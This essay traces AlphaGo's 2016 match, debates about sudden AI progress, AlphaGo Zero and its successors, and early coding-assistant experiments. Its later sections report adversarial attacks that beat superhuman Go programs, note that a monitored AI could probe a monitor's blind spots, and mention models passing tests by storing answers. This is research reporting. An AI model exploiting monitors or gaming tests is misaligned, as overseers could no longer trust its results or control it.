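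He also pointed to speed, as only five months separated the matches against Fan and Lee. But the work leading to the win over Lee took at least fifteen months, since the researchers' first paper on neural networks for Go had appeared in December 2014.

Yudkowsky argued that one company with a big insight had leapt far ahead of everyone else, as he expected to happen with more general AI. The economist Robin Hanson had disputed that expectation for years, and the two argued about it again in 2017. But Russell and Krakovna were struck that AlphaGo contained no big new idea. Yudkowsky became more worried because a new insight could produce a sudden jump, and Krakovna because no new insight had been necessary. If opposite descriptions of the same program both count as reasons for concern, the concern depends little on the program's design.

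### Researchers who saw a narrow system

Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After the match, Conn described him as worried about jobs but not about AI as a threat to human existence.

People who think AI progress means better narrow systems have a reason to expect trouble for workers well before any threat of extinction. A program that only plays Go threatens few jobs, but employers could replace many workers with a collection of narrow systems, each good at one task. A system that could escape human control would probably need a wider range of abilities.

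The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Conn that AI would both eliminate and create jobs, and that the big question was whether the people who lost their jobs could do the new ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish complained that stirring up fear about future AI distracts people from present problems such as bias, security and privacy. Both emphasised that the outcome depends on human choices, and most arguments for safety research rest on the same premise.

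Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fear. He told Le Roux that AlphaGo's win raised hopes for health and space exploration. That doesn't answer Russell, because a technology can be useful in medicine and still be hard to control.

Irpan (2016), an AI researcher who wrote notes after each game, did not think one win meant that general AI would arrive within a few years. He was more worried by AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game, when it followed good play with a run of terrible moves after a surprise move by Lee. He thought that AlphaGo evaluated its moves by assuming its opponent would play as it did, and that when it was losing, it chose moves that relied on mistakes Lee would never make. He doubted that DeepMind could ever establish the exact cause, because each decision came from a huge number of neural network calculations that nobody could interpret.

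Experts had grown used to AlphaGo's strange moves turning out well, so they hesitated to call a move a mistake even when it was one. At the press conference, a journalist asked what would happen if a medical system behaved like AlphaGo and doctors assumed it knew better. Demis Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype for a game and that healthcare software would need stringent testing. The risk the journalist raised doesn't depend on how soon general AI arrives.

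### Brundage's adjustments for hardware, data and effort

The most careful attempt to work out how much AlphaGo's results showed about AI methods came before the match, in an article by Brundage that FLI published on 8 March. The public evidence then consisted of DeepMind's own tests and the games against Fan. Brundage thought people should distinguish several "states of the art", as he had proposed in *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), such as the best result from a small team with a modest computer and the best result from a large team with a huge computer. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these two.

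More hardware raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional level with the same methods. DeepMind had tested one version of the program on different machines, at two seconds a move. With 48 processors and a single GPU, it had an Elo rating of about 2,200. Brundage judged this only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen, which had recently improved with the help of neural networks. On DeepMind's largest system, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, AlphaGo's rating was well over 3,000. A player rated 800 points higher than an opponent should win about 99% of their games.

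Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline results suggested. Some of his own figures show that hardware can't explain all of AlphaGo's lead. Facebook's Darkforest, which reached a solid 5 dan amateur rank, could use 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the standard single-machine AlphaGo, although it had far fewer CPUs. Brundage wanted to compare the two programs on the same hardware, but their designs made this difficult and Darkforest was offline.

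AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. Brundage did not know how much data its rivals had used, and he thought nobody could say how much AlphaGo depended on the human games until DeepMind trained it without them.

DeepMind had a large team that included people who were already experts in computer Go, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, and their knowledge shaped AlphaGo's design. Brundage said he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had achieved the same result by applying its existing Atari video game program to Go, which would have tested general methods with little human help.

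AlphaGo's advance was still substantial after these adjustments. Brundage thought it showed the gains from scale and also that neural networks could learn strategy as well as recognise patterns. He also saw no sign that progress slows at human level. AI's median score across Atari games was roughly comparable to people's for only a short time, around 2014 and 2015, before rising well above it.

His point about hardware also gives people worried about AI risk more reason for concern. He suggested that if DeepMind had done the project ten or twenty years later, cheaper computing might have taken the same methods from amateur to superhuman play in one step. When ability depends heavily on hardware, a rich organisation can make a large jump that nobody would predict from smaller groups' results.

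Brundage used the same data to make a forecast. He extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo ratings from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of five minutes, a factor of 150, and got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. Because DeepMind was also improving the software, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. He wrote before the match that a win should raise confidence that deep reinforcement learning improves with scale, and that a loss might mean some kinds of thinking were harder for it than people had believed. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had changed both its hardware and its software by then, so the match was not a clean test of his projection.

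### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in Go

Commentators often compared AlphaGo's win with the forecast that it was ten years away. Brundage knew of no systematic survey behind that figure, and other forecasts were much closer. Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, only one year too early.

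An incorrect forecast is weak evidence of a sudden jump in AI progress. Experts often guess badly about AI, whether it is moving quickly or slowly, and anyone who picks out the most pessimistic guess can make almost any result look sudden. The trend in past performance is better evidence because it records what programs actually did. If performance suddenly rises far above that trend, the way people build the programs has probably changed.

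Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a milestone comes five years before the usual forecast in 50% of cases when AI progress is fast and 30% when it is slow. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7. If a jump of ten years above trend happens in 20% of cases when progress is fast and 5% when it is slow, the ratio is 4.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, measures such jumps by how many years the old trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group judged that jumps of more than about ten years are rare. Grace (2020) later reported that a search through 37 technological trends had found ten jumps of more than a hundred years and another five of between ten and a hundred. The group was looking for abrupt cases, so those numbers probably overstate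 how common they are. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only a minor jump of about four years.

The same calculation can be done roughly for Go. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts public games between people and leading programs on one scale. It treats a 9-dan professional as equal to 9 dan on an extended amateur scale, each professional grade as a third of a handicap stone, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ grades. Those rules give the following results for four events.

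| Date | Result | Approximate strength of the program |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk wins two of three games with 11 stones against trainee professionals | 6 kyu |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone beats a 9-dan professional with four stones | 5.5 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats a 2-dan professional without a handicap | 6.7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats a 9-dan professional without a handicap | 9 dan |

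Go programs gained about 10.5 grades between the end of 1997 and March 2014, or 0.65 a year. They gained another 3.5 in the next two years, which would have taken about 5.4 years at the old rate. By this estimate, AlphaGo was a little over three years ahead of the trend when it beat Lee. This is consistent with Brundage's view that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early, and is well short of a ten-year jump.

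The estimate depends on several choices. At one dan a year, the rate Nick Bostrom used in 2014, the lead falls to a year and a half. But if the trend is drawn only from 2012 to 2014, when the handicap against top professionals stayed at four stones, it is nearly flat and AlphaGo looks like an enormous break from it. A win also gives only a rough minimum for a program's strength, so AlphaGo may have been further ahead than the table suggests. On the other hand, some of the jump came from more powerful hardware. One event in the record, in November 2014, used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used more than a thousand processors against Fan.

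Over a longer period, progress looks gradual. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, ending in 2017. Yudkowsky's claim was about the much smaller gap between the best players, so both can be true. How much warning Go suggests people will get therefore depends on which level of ability matters. If a system becomes dangerous only at the level of the best human experts, slow progress from beginner level may give little warning.

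People continued to disagree about the size of the jump. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating it. AI Impacts said it had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that could also play chess, had broken a trend. It added that a single break among many areas of AI research would not make others much more likely.

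### Public and government reactions in South Korea and China

The match caused much more alarm in South Korea than the researchers' statements might suggest. Lee was a national figure, and one newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy night when many people drank. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* also recorded a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI. A Nature report quoted by Slashdot described worries about what AI might become able to do and whether South Korea was falling behind in an important industry.

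On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI, according to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*. At a hastily arranged meeting the same day, President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late, by which she meant too late to compete. *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported that she proposed a council of about 20 experts and officials to make research spending more productive and coordinate plans for growth.

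A year later, Korea Exposé reported that the Park government had wanted South Korea to become a leader after years as a "fast follower", and had planned to train 6,500 experts in new industries. The government put 20.2 billion won into joint AI projects with companies, about 2% of the sum announced after the match, though it may have spent more through other programmes. For someone concerned about losing control of AI, this response could make matters worse, because it speeds up development without any matching effort on safety.

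In China, much of the early reaction was also competitive. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1. After AlphaGo's second win, he put his own chance of beating it at 60 to 70%, according to Asia Pacific Memo. Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016) reported that by the end of March a Chinese team was preparing to challenge AlphaGo with its own program. In July 2017 the government followed with a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came sixteen months after the match, so AlphaGo's influence is harder to establish than in South Korea, where the president named the match as her reason.

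A British Science Association survey found that 60% of people in Britain feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity. Conn discussed the survey alongside AlphaGo because both were in the news that week. But the survey came out during the match and had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show that AlphaGo caused these fears.

### Whether the match changed minds

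The clearest changes of opinion were about Go. Ke Jie lowered his estimate of human chances within days, but many others had already changed their minds in January, after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. The day before the match with Lee, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and users of Metaculus gave it 64%, so the win was only mildly surprising to them.

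Views about risk changed much less. AFP's *Game over?* (2016) quoted Ganascia on 8 March as saying that machines would not be able to automate everything the human mind can do. Four days later, with the match decided, he saw no cause for fear. Ng had also made his joke about Mars before the match, and Conn's description of his views afterwards is much the same. Among those more concerned about AI risk, Krakovna had already co-founded an organisation to reduce extreme risks, and Yudkowsky used the games to illustrate ideas he had been defending for years. The only change he recorded, about superhuman systems with exploitable flaws, came from the game AlphaGo lost.

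Irpan is the only one of these researchers who published numbers for general AI. After the fourth game, he was 75% confident that it would arrive in 20 to 40 years, and he thought research on AI risk had about the right amount of funding. After a discussion on Facebook, he lengthened his estimate to 30 to 55 years, with 50% confidence and more weight on the later part of the range. He had also decided that research on AI risk needed more funding.

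## Later Go programs and their weaknesses, 2017 to 2026

In October 2017, nineteen months after the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without any human games. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. This answered Miles Brundage's question about how much AlphaGo had depended on human games by showing that they were not required, at least for Go.

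### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo. It began with random moves and trained only on games against itself. Its input was the stones on the board and their recent history, without hand-made features. One neural network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer used rollouts.

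The most important change was in what the network learned from. In the original AlphaGo's self-play, a win made all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero had a separate target for every move, which came from its own search. For each position s, the network gives a probability p to every legal move and a value v that predicts the winner. The search uses these outputs to guide 1,600 simulations and visits some moves more often than others. The visit counts N then give a second set of probabilities, π:

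π(a) ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly π favours the most visited moves. When τ is 1, π is each move's share of the visits. Because the search looks ahead, π usually favours stronger moves than p does. Training pushes p, the network's first guess, towards π. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for training.

The training minimises this loss function:

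l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the third term, θ is the network's weights and c is a constant. This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

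Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicts a value of 0.2, a slight advantage. The search spends 320 simulations on the first move, 1,200 on the second and 80 on the third, so π is 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The player to move wins the game, so the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 1.12. If training makes the network's probabilities match π, the second term falls to 0.69, its minimum for this position. In similar positions, the search will then try the second move first and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

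DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero for three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, running on 4 TPUs while its opponent ran on 48. A second, larger network trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, the program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

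The 4 TPUs were the hardware AlphaGo Zero used to play matches, not the hardware it trained on. In training, it took about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take more than nine years to play one after another, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand at once to finish in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many.

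Doing without human knowledge also explains less of AlphaGo Zero's improvement than the paper's title suggests. Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but kept the human games and hand-made features. On DeepMind's Elo scale, the program that beat Lee scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain while still learning from human games. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's structure each added about 600 points.

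The team also trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate human experts. This version predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries and later came to prefer variations nobody had known. But it mastered ladders, which people teach to beginners, only late in training.

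### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that can learn any two-player strategy game from the rules, given "copious hardware". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then one of the best specialised chess programs. Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network could play only one.

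AlphaZero needed exact rules to work out which position would follow a move. MuZero (2020) worked without them by learning to predict the consequences of its actions, such as the reward, and searching through those predictions. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, notes that this extended the approach to Atari video games. MuZero still needed a score to learn from and an environment where it could practise a huge number of times.

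Self-play has also worked in games with hidden information, such as Stratego, where players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. Ataraxos had played 163 million games against itself, and it used a second network to guess the hidden pieces so that it could search plausible positions.

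### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had long argued about "foom", their word for a very rapid rise in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to believe that no single project would pull far ahead, because accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies mattered more than an AI system's basic design. But with AlphaGo Zero, a single laboratory had discarded centuries of Go knowledge, simplified the design, and produced a stronger program.

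Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. Within two years, they had gone from never having beaten a professional on even terms to being far better than any human. They did so without recursive self-improvement, on which most of his argument for foom had relied. He accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

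Hanson had already answered a similar claim about Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a single innovation can greatly improve one product but makes much less difference to a whole nation, whose output combines the work of many firms. In his view, a Go program is like a product, while an AI with human-level ability at most of an economy's mental tasks would have a scope more like a nation's. He therefore expected many teams to build such an AI from many small advances. He asked people who disagreed to collect data on software projects and show that AI was an exception.

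In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson called it one more simple and general tool, like the standard methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Such tools can beat people at particular tasks, he argued, but most useful software combines many of them in complicated ways. He therefore thought AlphaGo Zero gave little evidence about whether a few simple tools would ever be enough, and that the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

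That was a good test, and language models have mostly been evidence against Hanson's view. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised algorithms, without extra training for each task. This is much stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because the language models can do many kinds of task. Hanson had also estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long. His emphasis on combining tools has held up better. Hassabis expects general AI to need a broad model together with search, planning and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

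Yudkowsky's dismissal of human knowledge held for Go but not for general AI. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has produced a comparable system from self-play alone. General AI turned out to depend mainly on accumulated human culture, though a model can absorb it far faster than a person can.

DeepMind's lead in Go did not last either. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and by 2019 the freely available KataGo was beating ELF OpenGo. Rival companies have also stayed close to one another in AI more widely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. An Anthropic mathematician and a colleague at New York University announced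 a stronger solution in November.

AI has improved quickly, but no self-improving system has pulled far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky later said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity general systems needed, but he also thought this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

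Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo had several weaknesses a person could use, though after AlphaGo Zero it was natural to assume that Go programs had none. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network.

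The adversary started from random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaGo would have used its own network.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules used for computer Go gave the adversary the win even though it had played badly. The researchers then limited when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

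Researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo and exposed a deeper flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo's network wrongly rates the ring as safe, so KataGo doesn't defend it. The network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

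KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but only gradually. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulations for each move. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

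The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on the KGS server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

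Other people have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. AlphaGo is harder to judge because DeepMind never released it. But Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The problem is therefore probably not limited to KataGo.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

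KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image directly, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

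| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defending program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
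| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defending programs in the table played about as well as the best humans or better. Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training but failed against new ones, most of which were other versions of the ring. These rings look only slightly different to people, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them.

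The defences did make attacks harder. The fourth attack in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Still, training the attack took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it attacked. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues hope that a way to generate many different attacks with less computation would allow a complete defence.

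Because the vision transformer had the same flaw, the researchers suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself may rarely see positions it would not create, and so get little practice at judging them. If so, more self-play would do little to fix the flaw.

Later work has not removed this weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists KataGo's vulnerability to attack and ELF OpenGo's frequent mishandling of ladders among the known flaws of AlphaZero-style programs. The study instead uses solvers that prove whether a group of stones can survive. A proof has to cover every reply that matters, including those a good player would never choose, whereas a value network only estimates the result. The study analyses 83 problems solved in this way on the full board, but such proofs cover a local fight and can't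 yet guide a whole game.

### Average strength and reliability

An Elo rating is a kind of average of a player's results against the opponents they happen to meet. It works well if players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. The KataGo adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs put it thousands of points below, so no single rating can describe both results. People also could not tell from KataGo's high rating that such an opponent existed. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

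AlphaGo's victory in 2016 still stands, because the milestone was beating a top professional in an ordinary match. Lee had no copy of the program to practise against, and he was trying to play good Go. The attacks show that a program can beat every human expert and still make mistakes that a beginner could avoid. The KataGo results fit Yudkowsky's phrase "superhuman with bugs" better than Lee's single win did.

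For AI risk, the finding is mostly bad news. A company that judges an AI system by its average performance may put it in charge of something important without knowing that an attack that takes few resources can defeat it. The same applies when one AI system monitors another, if the monitored system can look for the monitor's blind spots. People may also find it hard to use such weaknesses to stop a dangerous system, since the ring attack took more than 2,000 days of GPU time to find, using a frozen copy of the target that could not adapt.

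Tseng and colleagues argue that reliability will probably be even harder in open-ended settings, because Go is well defined and its players expect to face an opponent. That is plausible, but the inference from Go is uncertain. Wang's team acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a language model learns from far more varied material than a program trained only by playing itself. On the other hand, users can type almost anything to a language model, while a Go opponent has only a few hundred legal moves each turn.

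### What carried over to later AI

Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero's creators hoped to use the system in materials research and protein folding. DeepMind solved protein structure prediction with AlphaFold 2 in 2020, and Hassabis presents this as part of AlphaGo's legacy. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, doubts that AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that looks for better algorithms, inherited any of AlphaGo's concepts. Hassabis likens AlphaEvolve's search through possible programs to AlphaGo's search for a move. They use different standards, since Hassabis counts shared ideas and institutional confidence while Dean looks for the same method.

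By Dean's stricter standard, the Go programs have had a real but modest influence on later systems. MuZero's general approach improved YouTube's video compression by about 4% and memory allocation on chips by a similar amount. More specialised versions improved chip layout, sorting routines, matrix multiplication and other such tasks by 5 to 30%. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

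These descendants all work on problems where a computer can score an answer exactly. Go fits this description unusually well because it has a clear winner and fixed rules, which let a program work out what any move leads to without trying it in the real world. A program that plays itself also has an opponent that improves at the same rate as it does. ITPro reported that Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, called Go the "perfect challenge" because its simple rules produce such complex play.

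Programs with automatic tests share part of this advantage, as do mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. But winning is the whole aim in Go, while tests cover only some of what a programmer wants. A model asked for a sorting function could pass the tests by storing the right answers to them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the creativity that lets reinforcement learning find new strategies can also produce solutions that satisfy a reward as written but go against its intent.

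Language models also get less information from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in the introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo. A model may write more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) before a test passes or fails, and simple reinforcement learning then has to separate the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. AlphaGo Zero's search provided a better target at every move. In this respect, language models train more like the original AlphaGo in its self-play stage, which used the final result of each game to adjust every move.

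Hassabis doesn't specify which of AlphaGo's techniques the Gemini models use. Learning from checked results has clearly carried over to language models, but there is much less evidence that they depend on AlphaGo's kind of tree search. A language model also chooses from tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, far more than a Go player has legal moves.

Learning from checked results has since spread far beyond games. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, responded that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. But Understanding AI raised the possibility that such skill may not extend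 far beyond mathematics and code, so that models able to prove great theorems would still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

Both could be right, because only some of the work of building AI is easy to test. Patel's introduction to the Jang interview makes roughly the same distinction. Language models could already run experiments and tune settings quite well, but still struggled to choose the next question and get out of research dead ends. A computer can measure within hours whether a new setting makes training faster, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

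## The first trials of AI coding assistants, 2021 to 2024

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, predicted the next few lines of code from what was already on the programmer's screen. Researchers and companies began running experiments on such tools in 2022. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) distinguish three generations of tools: code completion from 2021, chat-based programming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then coding agents. Programmers have moved on from the early tools, so the results of those experiments are out of date, but people still quote them and often compare figures that measure different things.

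### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Copilot ran on a version of OpenAI's language model Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. A programmer could type a description of a function and let Codex write the function underneath. GitHub gave Copilot to testers in June 2021 and released it to the public a year later.

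The team measured Codex's ability with 164 short problems, which they wrote by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem described a function, and automated tests checked the model's answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for about 70%.

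The team estimated the chance of success within k attempts by generating n programs for a problem and counting the number c that passed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 200 programs pass, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt and 75% with 100. A model can therefore score well with 100 attempts even if nearly all its answers are wrong, and a programmer without tests has to find the right one. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the team used the tests to pick the best of 100 answers, but only 44.5% when the team picked the answer with the highest probability under the model.

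Codex also did badly on longer instructions. A person who can program two simple steps, such as converting text to lower case, can usually program ten, but when Chen and colleagues chained such steps together, each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three.

### AlphaCode in programming contests

In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote whole programs to solve contest problems. These problems are harder than the Codex ones because the contestant has to work out a method as well as write the code. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on past contest problems with their solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode went through three steps:

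1. The model wrote a very large number of candidate programs.
2. The system ran them on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave wrong outputs.
3. It grouped the remaining programs and chose a few to submit.

Contest judges use hidden tests, so a program that passed the examples could still fail. Even hidden tests can be too weak. In earlier collections of contest problems, Li and colleagues found that at least 30% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They cut this to 4% in their own collection by adding more tests.

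DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, close to the middle of the field. No computer system had done this well in such contests before, but AlphaGo had reached a much higher level in Go. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) pointed out that only DeepMind had evaluated AlphaCode so far.

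### A web server written with and without Copilot

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested whether an assistant helps people with their work, which contest results don't show. They believed theirs was the first controlled experiment on this question in professional programming. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

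In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned a reply as text, without connecting to a network. The researchers timed participants from when they opened the project until their code first passed all 12 tests, which participants could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

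The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group 161 minutes, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Copilot very probably helped with this task, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who completed the task and a survey. Ten people in the Copilot group and fifteen in the other did not, which makes the comparison between the randomly assigned groups less reliable. For example, if the slowest programmers were more likely to give up without Copilot, the true gain was larger than 55.8%.

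The researchers also asked participants who had used Copilot how much it had helped, and the others how much it would have helped. Both groups said 35% on average, although the second group had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot. This suggests that people learned little about how much time the tool was saving them from using it for an hour.

### Field experiments at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly selected developers before the rest. The main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product.

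Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and it took two reminders in February 2023 to raise this to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because people who try new tools may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers instead compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who had not, and then scaled up the difference:

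effect of using Copilot = difference in output between the groups / difference in the share using Copilot

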